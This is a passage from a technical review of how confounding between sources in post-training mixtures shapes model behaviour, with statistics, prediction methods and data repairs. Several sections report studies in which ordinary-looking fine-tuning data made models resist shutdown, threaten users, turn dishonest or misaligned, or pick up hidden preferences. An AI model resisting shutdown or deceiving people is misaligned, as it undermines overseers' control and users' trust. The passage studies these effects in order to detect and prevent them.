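Here $\bar\delta$ is the average weighted by $1/v_s$, and $k$ is the number of sources. If the true link is the same everywhere, $Q$ should be close to $k - 1$. $I^2$ estimates how much of the variation is due to real differences rather than chance, and is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. The eight stroke trials that could be compared had a $Q$ of 12.8 and an $I^2$ of 45 per cent, so Fisher and colleagues cautioned that having a carer might not reliably indicate who benefits. In the example of the two coding sources, $Q$ is about 830 and $I^2$ is over 99 per cent.

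Large sources make even trivial differences statistically significant, and $I^2$ also approaches 100 per cent as the estimates become more precise. For a mixture, a plot of each source's $\delta_s$ is therefore more useful than a test. The possible patterns have different explanations:

| Link in the pool | Links within sources | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Near zero | Sources differ in both the feature and the response (confounding) |
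| Strong | Strong, same direction | An intended link, or an artefact inside one or more sources |
| Near zero | Strong, opposite directions | Links that cancel in the pool |
| Strong | Cannot be estimated | No source has prompts both with and without the feature |

Another check is to leave out one source at a time and recalculate the association in the pooled data. Leaving out NuminaMath reduces the LaTeX gap from 54 points to zero. If LaTeX is equally rare in the other sources, leaving out Persona MATH reduces the gap to 46 points, and leaving out OpenMathInstruct 2 reduces it to 52. The association therefore depends on the contrast between NuminaMath and all the other sources, and no other single source contributes much to it.

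A stricter version is to train a small classifier to predict the response type from prompt features in all sources but one, then test it on the remaining source. This shows whether a link holds in a source the classifier wasn't trained on. When Schuler and Schuler held out the study of one gene, *Shh*, all their classifiers performed at chance or below, apparently because mutants had larger skulls than controls in that study but not in the others. The test can't be used for a response type that occurs in only one source, because the classifier would have no examples of it to learn from.

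### Groups within a source that nobody recorded

A source label may be too coarse. CoCoNot has one label, but its 250 or so invention questions form a distinct batch among about 11,000 prompts. Suppose all of these questions get a rebuttal, compared with 30 per cent of the other CoCoNot prompts and 1 per cent of prompts elsewhere. If the question template occurs nowhere else, the gap is 99 points in the pool and 70 points within CoCoNot. A team would conclude that the association holds within CoCoNot. With separate labels for the batches, it would find that no batch contains the template both with and without a rebuttal, and that it can't separate the effect of the template from the effects of the batch's other properties.

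Different prompt writers, generating models or formatting instructions can also divide a source into batches. The pooling formula applies to batches too, so merging them can create an association within what looks like a single source. The best remedy is to record these details when building the dataset. For an existing dataset, a team can cluster the prompts or search for repeated templates and use the resulting groups as provisional batches. However, if the team clusters on the feature it wants to test, each group will contain only one value of that feature, so no comparison will be possible.

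*Negative controls* can reveal batches that a team has missed. A negative control is a comparison that should show no link, so a link suggests bias. The control could be a formatting detail unrelated to what the user wants, such as two spaces after a full stop. This detail may be associated with code in the pool because it is common in a coding source. If the association persists within that source, the source probably contains batches that differ in both spacing and response type, which makes other within-source estimates less reliable. Finding no link is weaker evidence that there are no hidden batches, because batches may differ in other ways.

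A related check is to randomly shuffle the feature among the prompts within each source. This keeps the feature's share of each source the same but removes any association within it. Any association that remains in the pool comes from differences between sources. In the LaTeX example, all 54 points remain.

The *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a link. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the bound behind it, which extends a 1950s argument about smoking and lung cancer. Let $RR$ be the ratio of the response rate with the feature to the rate without it. Two other ratios describe the unrecorded factor, which here is the batch:

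- $RR_{FU}$ is the largest ratio, over all batches, between a batch's share of the prompts with the feature and its share of those without.
- $RR_{UR}$ is the highest response rate in any batch divided by the lowest, comparing prompts with the same value of the feature.

Batches can inflate the observed ratio by a factor of at most

$$B = \frac{RR_{FU} \times RR_{UR}}{RR_{FU} + RR_{UR} - 1}.$$

To explain the link completely, $B$ must be at least $RR$. If the two associations are equally strong, each must reach

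$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

If one of them is weaker than $E$, the other must be stronger for the factor to account for the whole link. Peña (2021) emphasises in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* that the factor can't do this when both are below $E$.

The LaTeX table illustrates this with a recorded factor, the source. The observed ratio is 6.4, so the E-value is 12.3. The source's association with the response exceeds this, because 65 per cent of responses in NuminaMath use sympy and none do elsewhere, which makes the ratio infinite. Its association with LaTeX is only 6.4, the ratio of 98.7 to 15.4 per cent. When one association is infinite, $B$ equals the other, so the source is just strong enough to explain the link. If 5 per cent of responses elsewhere used sympy, the observed ratio would be 4.50 and the E-value 8.5. The source's associations would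 be 13 and 6.4, giving a $B$ of 4.52, which is again just enough to explain the link.

When the source is known, adjusting for it directly is better than calculating an E-value. The E-value is more useful for a link that remains within a source. For example, a within-source ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of 2.4. Two generating models could easily differ by a factor of 2.4 in both formatting and response style, so a team should check for batches before treating such a weak link as a real property of the source.

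Peña's alternative requires only the highest and lowest response rates across batches, not how the feature is distributed among them. The resulting interval always includes no effect. In data on smoking and mortality with an observed ratio of 1.28, even the narrowest possible interval runs from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.28. A team that wants to rule out hidden batches as the explanation therefore needs some information about which batches contain the feature.

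### Where the analogy with causal inference strains

Epidemiologists use these tools to estimate effects in the world. If a drug's apparent benefit disappears after they adjust for age, the data give no reason to prescribe it. A developer already knows that a prompt containing LaTeX doesn't have to be answered with sympy, and wants to know whether a model will learn that link from the data. Because the model trains on the pooled data without source labels, it can learn an association that doesn't exist within any source. A within-source estimate of zero therefore shows that the risk comes from combining the sources, but does not show that the mixture is safe.

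Experiments support this concern. In one, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) created a correlation between question templates and an attribute such as a person's profession in synthetic fine-tuning data. Without the correlation, a check based on the model's uncertainty detected made-up answers almost perfectly. As the correlation grew stronger, the check failed badly, and most other detection methods also got worse. The model's behaviour depended on the strength of this correlation in training, even though the template had no real connection to anyone's profession.

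The pooled association isn't an exact measure of the risk either, because a model can also use the task to predict the response. A third comparison therefore holds the task constant and ignores the source. For example, a team could gather all the school word problems in the mixture and compare sympy use between those with and without LaTeX. If the gap disappears, the pooled association is less worrying.

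Whether a source cue does harm also depends on where people use the model. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, using clinical notes from two sources. In training, 50 per cent of the notes from one source and 20 per cent from the other mentioned drug abuse. An ordinary classifier could use any wording typical of the first source as evidence of drug abuse. The adjusted classifier received the source as an extra input during training, and for a new note it averaged its predictions over both possible sources:

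$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

When drug abuse became relatively more common in the second source, the adjusted classifier did better, by up to 0.06 on a precision–recall score that runs from 0 to 1. When the original imbalance grew stronger, the ordinary classifier did better by 0.01 to 0.02. An epidemiologist would call the ordinary classifier's use of the source a bias in both cases, but it improved predictions in the second. An assistant's users aren't drawn from the training sources in fixed proportions, so a developer can't count on such cues to keep helping.

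The comparison can also miss an artefact inside a source, such as the link between the word "nobody" and the contradiction label in SNLI. That link may be about equally strong in the pool and within SNLI, so a search for large differences would not flag it. A team therefore also has to review strong within-source links and decide which are intended.

### An experiment to test the comparison

No published study appears to have compared pooled and within-source associations in a post-training mixture and then checked the flagged pairs in a trained model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest. It confirmed one pooled correlation, involving the phrase "I hope it is correct", in Tülu 3, but did not compare sources. Murray and colleagues traced behaviours back to data. They describe this approach as complementary to starting from the data, and suggest combining the two.

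Tülu 3 would be a good subject because its data and post-SFT model are public. Researchers could choose about 200 pairs of features and response types, in roughly equal numbers from each pattern in the earlier table and from a group with no link. They would choose the pairs from the data alone and publish their predictions before testing the model. For each pair, they would take ordinary prompts, add the feature without changing the meaning, and measure how much more often the response type occurs. About 700 prompts in each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the response rate from 10 to 15 per cent. They should also run the same prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for comparison, in case the edits themselves change the answers.

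This part requires no training and would show whether pooled, within-source or within-task associations best predict the model's behaviour. To establish the cause, the researchers would then retrain the 8-billion-parameter model on altered mixtures for a few of the pairs. In one mixture, they would rewrite prompts to make the feature equally common in every source while keeping any links within sources. In another, they would remove only the links within sources. If confounding between sources matters as much as the pooling formula suggests, the first change should greatly weaken links like the one between LaTeX and sympy, and the second should have little effect on them. If pairs with strong pooled links but no within-source links rarely affected the original model, developers could give them lower priority than artefacts within sources.

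## Predicting a model's behaviour from its training data

Counts show what a mixture contains, but what a model learns from it also depends on the model. Some side effects have no visible counterpart in the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A cross-tabulation would not have found this, because nobody would have thought to count dishonesty in business examples. Several methods therefore try to predict the model's behaviour before the full training run.

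### Simulating fine-tuning with an average

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this prediction task Data2Behavior. Their method needs a model whose internal activity they can read and change, the candidate dataset, and test questions that would reveal the behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Run the model, as it is before fine-tuning, on each training example. In every layer, record the hidden state at the example's last token. This is a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far.
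2. Average these hidden states over all $n$ examples, separately for each layer $l$:
$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}.$$
3. Give the model a test question and add a multiple of the average to its activity $a^{(l)}$ in each layer:
$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}.$$
4. Sample answers and count how often the behaviour occurs.

The method doesn't change the model's weights. It assumes that fine-tuning would push the model's activity towards what is typical of the data, and that adding the average imitates this push.

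The main test used datasets from models that had been told to love pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had screened out every example that hinted at the preference, and the panda data were plain lists of numbers. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The table shows the percentage of answers that named the target.

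| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

Two predictions are close, the one for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York has the wrong sign. Fine-tuning on ordinary comparison data also cut the New York rate, to 0.8 per cent, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference. The method failed to predict the drop in either dataset.

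A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in any of the four datasets, even though the judge's instructions explained that data can carry hidden signals. They were unlikely to find anything, because the researchers had already filtered the data with keywords and language models. Adding a random vector instead of the average produced the target at most 1.7 per cent of the time.

In a second test, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8 per cent of 200 attack prompts before fine-tuning. Training on four datasets without openly harmful requests, two of them code, raised this to between 41.9 and 47.9 per cent, and the method correctly predicted a rise each time. For one dataset, however, adding the average raised the rate to 47.3 per cent and subtracting it raised the rate to 48.0 per cent, which is hard to explain if the average points towards what the model will learn.

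The choice of $\alpha$ is another weakness. The best value varies with the model and the task, so the researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In an appendix, they describe this value as the largest at which the answers stay coherent. A team could apply that rule without knowing the outcome, but the published figures don't show how well a value fixed in advance would do. The researchers also counted any change below a threshold as no change, and set the threshold separately for each model and task.

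Across the paper's four comparisons, the method took between 10 and 27 per cent as long as fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, the panda prediction took 449 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, while fine-tuning took 2,519. Four examples were enough to predict a rise in the preference for Reagan, but every example in that dataset came from a model with that preference. Wang and colleagues left mixtures of biased and ordinary data for future work.

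### How well people and language models can guess

A simpler approach is to read the data and guess how the model will behave. To measure how well this works, Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses. Training Qwen3-1.7B on any one of them raises the rate of one of eight behaviours, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user and recommending academic careers. One dataset of everyday questions and answers makes the model apologise repeatedly when a user criticises it. An automated pipeline generated, rewrote or filtered candidate datasets and kept those that changed the behaviour. Part of the search also favoured data that looked natural and gave no hint of the effect.

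The human study used 64 of these datasets and 25 machine-learning researchers. Each participant read nine datasets and chose, for each, which of the eight behaviours it would cause. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. One of the nine was a check that displayed its behaviour openly. Four participants failed it, and the other 21 made 168 predictions about the real datasets.

Scoring was harder than expected because most datasets changed several behaviours. Ye and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the small model twice more on each of the 64 datasets and accepted as correct either the intended behaviour or any behaviour that appeared in both runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under this rule and under the stricter rule they had planned.

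| What counts as correct | Guessing at random | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50 | 63 | 86 |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5 | 21 | 57 |

About 67 per cent of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, so under the lenient rule a participant who always chose that answer would have beaten the average researcher without reading anything. That answer also accounts for most of the extra credit that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, received under this rule. The stricter row is therefore a better measure of insight into the data, and GPT-5.6 Sol is still far ahead of the researchers there.

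More expensive models did not always do better. Ye and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-5.6, using list price as a stand-in for size. On the 64 datasets, Luna (the cheapest) named the intended behaviour 44 per cent of the time, Terra 45 per cent and Sol (the most expensive) 61 per cent. Over the whole collection, Sol did best on datasets whose responses came from a model instructed to hold the trait, while Terra or Luna did best on those that came from direct optimisation.

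These datasets are harder to read than ordinary ones because much of the search for them selected for surprise. Nobody has tried to hide the side effects in an ordinary source, so a reader may do better there. In other respects, the test was easier than a real audit. The models had the information that every dataset had an effect, and they picked it from a list of eight. Ye and colleagues had dropped the option "none of the above" because the models chose it too often, so the study doesn't measure how often a reader would wrongly flag a harmless source. In an open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four possible side effects for each dataset. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of the datasets and didn't match it at all for another 19 per cent.

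The answers used to score predictions are also somewhat uncertain. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary post-training data could push some behaviours over the original threshold, so they set a stricter one for an extended collection, based on 40 models each trained on 150 random examples from Tülu 3. When they retrained on 540 of the datasets that had passed, only 66 per cent passed again. Some apparent prediction failures therefore reflect variation between training runs.

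### Screening with persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. To find the vector $v$, a team averages the model's activity over responses that show the trait and subtracts the average over responses that don't. It can then score each training example by how far the example would move the model in that direction:

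$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\big]\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the response in the dataset, $y_i'$ is the response the model would naturally give to the same prompt, and $h$ is the activity. The subtraction matters because training on a sycophantic response changes a model little if the model would have written that response anyway.

*Where do LLM values come from* (2026) tested this kind of screening on 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the values by average score and compared the ranking with how the values changed in training. Most correlations were positive, but the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values change together when a model starts to refuse more or less often, so a method that detects only a shift in refusals would appear to predict dozens of values.

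Text embeddings did better for SFT overall, but the method still has some advantages. On a dataset of buggy code, comparing the texts using a general embedding model failed because the prompts looked like harmless programming, while the model's own activity gave a moderate correlation. Scoring 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions to scoring all of it.

A positive score does not by itself mean that the trait will increase, because the vector may include a generic component, such as fluent prose, that almost any dataset would share. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing several datasets on the same trait, which requires fine-tuning the model on some known datasets first. *Where do LLM values come from* compares many traits within one dataset, which ranks the traits but does not estimate how much each will change.

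Changing what the preferred responses are compared with can reverse the prediction. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the score predicted that training would make the model safer. But the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself, and training made the model less safe.

A team that screens data before training has to take its vectors from an earlier version of the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for using earlier vectors, since it found that vectors for four traits, extracted early in pretraining, still steered the finished Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The directions evidently survive training, but this result doesn't show how far a given dataset will move the model along them.

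### Predicting changes that depend on the prompt

An average over a whole dataset can indicate that a model will write more code, but not that it will do so when the wording is formal. *Anatomy of Post-Training* addresses this for preference data, and nobody has to name a trait first. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the prompts, and features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. It then groups features that tend to vary together. For prompt group $k$ and response group $m$, it computes

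$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in S(k)} u_{i,m} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin S(k)} u_{i,m},$$

where $S(k)$ contains the examples whose prompts show group $k$ most strongly, and $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the preferred response shows group $m$ than the rejected one does. A large value predicts that the model will change in this way on prompts of this kind.

In Olmo 3's preference data, this comparison suggested that a model would go along more readily with speculative physics and add more links on sensitive topics. Both behaviours became more common after training. Overall, the predictions explained 58 per cent of the variation in how the model changed. When the same team ignored the type of prompt, the figure was 90 per cent.

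One likely reason is that many prompt groups make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. Still, a pair is not safe to ignore just because its share is small, since CoCoNot's 250 invention questions are an even smaller part of Tülu 3's mixture. SFT data also lack a rejected response for comparison. A team could use the model's own response instead, as persona-vector screening does, but the paper tested only preference data.

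### Pilot runs

The most direct way to predict what a model will learn is to train a smaller one and test it. For surface features, a pilot run could work as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the mixture, or on a sample of it.
2. Take ordinary prompts and write a second version of each that changes one surface feature and nothing else. For example, replace "explain" with "elucidate".
3. Sample responses to both versions from the model before and after fine-tuning, and classify each response by type.
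4. Calculate how much the edit changes the rate of the response type, and subtract the change that was already there before fine-tuning:

$$D = \big[P_{\text{after}}(R \mid F) - P_{\text{after}}(R \mid \neg F)\big] - \big[P_{\text{before}}(R \mid F) - P_{\text{before}}(R \mid \neg F)\big].$$

The subtraction removes effects that the model learned in pretraining or that the edit causes by making the prompt clumsy. Changing one feature at a time shows which feature is responsible, whereas comparing naturally occurring formal and plain prompts would also pick up differences in subject.

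Using the same prompts in both versions makes the test fairly precise. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, 80 of 1,000 prompts get code only in the formal version and 30 get it only in the plain version. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{80 + 30 - (80-30)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.010,$$

or about one point. If the same edit had no effect before fine-tuning, a link of this size would be easy to detect.

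Choosing the sample is harder. A random 5 per cent of Tülu 3's mixture would have 47,000 examples but only about 12 of the invention questions, probably too few to teach the model anything. Including all 250 would make them 20 times as common as in the real mixture. Training a small model on the whole mixture avoids both problems but takes more compute. A team without enough compute for that can run one pilot with each kind of sample and treat a link that appears in only one of them as uncertain. The instability that Ye and colleagues found is a reason to repeat each pilot with a different random seed.

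Putting training examples in a model's prompt is a poor substitute for fine-tuning on them, though it takes less compute. Emergent misalignment, for instance, appears after fine-tuning on insecure code but not when a model reads the same examples in its prompt. *Training model to predict its own generalization*, a project led by Tianyi Qiu, tried to improve predictions made from such examples. The researchers fine-tuned models on many small datasets and recorded their answers to questions from other domains. They then trained a model to give those answers after seeing only a few examples from the relevant dataset. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, this method predicted the effects of fine-tuning on bad advice better than prompting without this training did, but it failed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. People could probably have guessed the effects that the larger model predicted.

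Researchers do not appear to have tested whether the links found in a pilot run with edited prompts also appear in a larger model. Murray and colleagues made similar edits, but used them to test a finished model.

### From small models to large ones

The best evidence on transfer comes from Ye and colleagues, who found their datasets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and then trained five other models on them. In Qwen3-14B, 82 per cent of the datasets raised the same behaviour, and 72 per cent did so in all five models. Surprising effects transferred less often. Among datasets whose behaviour none of the three GPT-5.6 auditors had identified, 53 per cent raised it in all five models, compared with 84 per cent of those the auditors identified correctly.

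These figures show how often an effect in a small model also occurs in a larger one. They can't show how often a larger model has an effect that the small one lacks, because the search kept only datasets that had produced an effect in the small model. There is some reason to worry about such cases. *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports that several surprising effects found by others in much larger models, such as personas from particular historical periods, could not be reproduced in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that size was the reason. Links between a surface feature and a response type may be easier to detect with a small model, since in Tülu 3 the smallest of three models showed them most consistently.

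Other studies have compared rankings of datasets rather than behaviours. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked selections of SFT data by how well models did after training on them. In a single check, the rankings for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82.

Training settings can matter as much as model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. At a commonly used learning rate, the rankings from a model of 125 million parameters were very different from those from a carefully tuned model of 1 billion. At a much lower learning rate, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95. This result concerns average prediction error in pretraining, and a very low rate might change a fine-tuned model too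 little to show a rare link. It would be safer to run the pilot at two learning rates and see whether the same links appear.

### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What the team must name first | False alarms | Cost | Interactions between sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average activity | The behaviour, through test questions | None for four preferences on ordinary data, after small changes were set to zero | 10–27% of fine-tuning | Mostly missed |
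| A language model reads the data | Nothing | Unknown | A few model calls per small dataset | Untested |
| Persona vectors | The trait | Likely if a team reads one score in isolation | One pass through a small sample, plus the model's own responses | Missed by the average score |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | No rate reported | A trained autoencoder and a pass through the data | Shows links in the pool, but not whether the model will learn them |
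| Pilot run | The surface feature and the response type | Measurable with repeated runs and irrelevant edits | Fine-tuning a small model, several times | Visible if the sample includes both sources |

The last column separates the approaches most clearly. When a team pools sources, the average activity for the pool is just a weighted average of the sources' own averages:

$$\bar h_{\text{pool}} = \sum_s w_s\,\bar h_s,$$

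where $w_s$ is the share of examples from source $s$. The average persona score follows the same rule, so the pool's score can never exceed that of its highest-scoring source. In the experiment in which number lists taught a model German, adding clean lists reduced those written for Michael to less than 5 per cent of the pool. Either method would therefore have predicted a weaker effect, yet only then did the model answer in German.

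Averages are better suited to checking a new source for a broad change, such as more refusals or more flattery, because they need little compute and few examples. For a link between a surface feature and a response type, counts can identify candidates and a pilot run can test them. Skipping fine-tuning also saves little time when the dataset is small, since the panda run took only 42 minutes on one processor.

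## Repairing the mixture or the training

The right repair depends on what the diagnostics found. If no examples combine a particular feature with a particular response, someone has to write them. If such examples exist but are rare, the team can often rebalance the existing data. Changing the training procedure makes most sense when an unwanted pattern appears in so many examples that removing them would also remove what the dataset was meant to teach.

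| What the diagnostics show | Repair to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A combination is missing | Write new examples | The new batch has a cue of its own |
| All combinations exist, in very unequal numbers | Match, reweight or edit | A few examples count too much |
| A small set of examples teaches the behaviour | Remove or rewrite them | The model already had the behaviour |
| A whole source has a harmful effect | Leave it out | The model loses the skill it taught |
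| A known pattern runs through most examples | Name it in the training prompts | Wanted behaviour weakens too |
| An unknown trait runs through a dataset with one purpose | Block the main direction of change | That direction may be the task |

### Writing the missing examples

Adding questions about things that people did invent reduced Tülu 3's false denials. The number of new examples can be small. In the work on refusals, 248 well-matched examples had more effect than 22,000 general ones.

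Examples added to break an unwanted association have to show the response the developers want, not merely lack the one they don't want. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on responses that were nearly all in French and in capital letters, aiming to teach it only the French. A small share of the examples were not in capitals. The model kept much more of its French when those examples were in French than when they had neither trait. With either kind of example, the model rarely used capitals under an ordinary prompt.

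New examples form a new batch, and the pooling formula applies to them too. Suppose a team asks one language model for 250 questions about true inventions, and the model tends to put a sentence of background before each one. The fine-tuned model could then learn to accept a premise when there is background and deny it when there is none. To prevent this, the team can have the same model write false-premise questions in the same style, so the style no longer predicts the answer. Training a small classifier to tell the new prompts from the old ones will show whether an obvious difference remains.

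### Matching and reweighting

If every combination exists, the simplest way to balance a mixture is *matching*, which means discarding examples until the sources have the same mix of features. This can remove most of the data. Schuler and Schuler kept only 924 of their 5,814 mouse scans. Reducing LaTeX in NuminaMath to the 0.07 per cent found in the other mathematics sources would leave about 35 of its 14,720 LaTeX prompts.

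*Reweighting* keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. An example from source $s$ with the value $v$ of the variable to be balanced gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(v)}{P(v \mid s)},$$

which is the value's share of the whole pool divided by its share of that source. Epidemiologists call this a stabilised inverse-probability weight. In SFT, the weight multiplies the example's term in the loss:

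$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Sampling examples in proportion to their weights has the same effect on average.

In the clinical notes that Ding and colleagues used, for example, 41.1 per cent of the 2,528 notes from the University of Washington recorded past or current drug abuse, compared with 19.8 per cent of the 1,877 notes from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients. The pooled rate is 32.0 per cent.

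| Notes | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, drug abuse | 1,040 | 0.78 | 810 |
| Washington, no drug abuse | 1,488 | 1.15 | 1,718 |
| MIMIC, drug abuse | 371 | 1.62 | 601 |
| MIMIC, no drug abuse | 1,506 | 0.85 | 1,276 |

After weighting, the rate is 32.0 per cent in both sources, so wording typical of one hospital no longer predicts drug abuse just because of where the note came from. In the two-source pooling formula, this sets the first bracket to zero. A team can instead balance the surface feature, which sets the second bracket to zero.

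No weight in this example is above 2. For LaTeX in Tülu 3's mathematics data, under the earlier assumptions, balancing the feature gives very different numbers. LaTeX occurs in 4.5 per cent of the pooled prompts, so a NuminaMath prompt with LaTeX gets a weight of 0.19, while one of the 189 LaTeX prompts from other sources gets a weight of 64. (The earlier figure of 330 was for raising those sources to NuminaMath's own rate.) The gap in sympy use falls from 54 points to zero, but those 189 prompts now supply 81 per cent of the weight on LaTeX. A standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

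$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 289 for the 14,909 prompts with LaTeX. Any quirk of the 189 prompts, such as a shared topic or author, would therefore become a large part of what the model learns about LaTeX.

Analysts often cap extreme weights. With a cap of 10, the gap in this example would still be 27 points, half of what it was.

Moderate repetition seems to work in fine-tuning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran six experiments in which 95 per cent of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one and 5 per cent showed only the wanted trait. Repeating the 5 per cent until they filled a quarter of training, about five times their natural share, reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating them more than that did not consistently help. When the researchers trained on the 5 per cent alone for as long as the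 full runs, showing the model each example about 20 times as often, response quality fell substantially. These results do not support a weight anywhere near 64.

Developers can also change the feature itself. For example, a script can add LaTeX to about 62,000 prompts in the other mathematics sources, which would raise the share containing LaTeX to 23 per cent, the same as in NuminaMath. The markup should match NuminaMath's style, since a different style would give the model a new way to recognise the source. Features like formal vocabulary are harder to edit because a language model would have to rewrite the prompts and might change what they ask for.

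Balancing one feature doesn't correct imbalances in the others. If NuminaMath's prompts are also longer or use particular phrases, a model can still recognise the source and answer with sympy. The team can check for this by running the source classifier from the audit on problems of the same type. If the classifier still identifies NuminaMath easily, the data contains other cues that the model could use.

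### Backdoor adjustment for text from two hospitals

Ding and colleagues changed the classifier instead of reweighting the hospital notes. The classifier learned from each note's source hospital as well as its text, and averaged its predictions over both hospitals. Landeiro and Culotta had developed this method for text. It is called *backdoor adjustment* because it closes the "back door" path in the causal graph that runs from the text to the label through the source.

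The researchers used a logistic regression that penalized large coefficients, and they coded the source as 10 instead of 1. This lets a small coefficient, which incurs little penalty, give the source a large effect, so the model is less likely to use words typical of one hospital as a substitute. Coding the source as 1 or 100 gave similar results on average, but those results varied more between runs.

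Ding and colleagues tested the method in 1,287 combinations of settings, using 2,000 notes for training and 500 for testing, and varied how common drug abuse was at each hospital in the test set. When the input was a simple list of the words in each note, the adjusted classifier's precision–recall score stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the ordinary one's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The adjusted classifier was steadier, but slightly worse than the ordinary one when the original imbalance grew. It was less steady when a small neural network turned each note into a list of 384 numbers than when it used the word lists. This is a bad sign for language models, whose internal representations are far richer and probably reveal the source in many more ways. Ding and colleagues left fine-tuning a neural network with this adjustment to future work.

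A generative version would put a source label in every training prompt. For each user question, the system would draw a label at random, in proportion to the size of the sources, and generate an answer under that label. In the mathematics example, every prompt would get the NuminaMath label 19 per cent of the time, so about 12 per cent of answers would use sympy, whether or not the prompt contained LaTeX. This would remove the link between LaTeX and sympy, but chance would decide which users got sympy. A classifier avoids this randomness by averaging its predicted probabilities across labels, but a Python program and a worked solution in prose can't be averaged into a sensible answer.

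It would be more useful to give every mathematics prompt the label of the source whose style the developers prefer. This requires the sources to overlap in subject matter, because the model has never seen a mathematics problem with a safety dataset's label and could respond unpredictably. The developers also couldn't leave the label out of some training prompts so that the model could work without it, because those prompts would again teach the model to guess the source from the LaTeX.

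### Removing the examples that seem responsible

Another possible repair is to find the examples that teach a behaviour, delete them and retrain. In 2026 Rosser and Lee tested this on Olmo 3 and found that it mostly failed.

Full retraining was too expensive, so the researchers ran a smaller version of the training. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of one of Olmo 3's SFT datasets that kept the same mix of categories. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing.

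For each behaviour, they scored every training example with several methods, including a language model that read the example, a probe on the model's internal activity, and EK-FAC, which uses gradients to estimate each example's influence. They removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples with the highest scores, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the 10 per cent that the methods identified as responsible did not make the model use that combination less. Removal guided by one probe appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on everything. Bold text allowed a more direct test, since a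 script can find all of it. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples blamed for it made the model refuse less. A model trained only on coding problems did not refuse more than the original model, but it refused more after the researchers added the blamed examples to its training data.

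The scoring methods themselves can work. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on this mixture made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. They used each method to remove half of the mixture.

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
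|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Model activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
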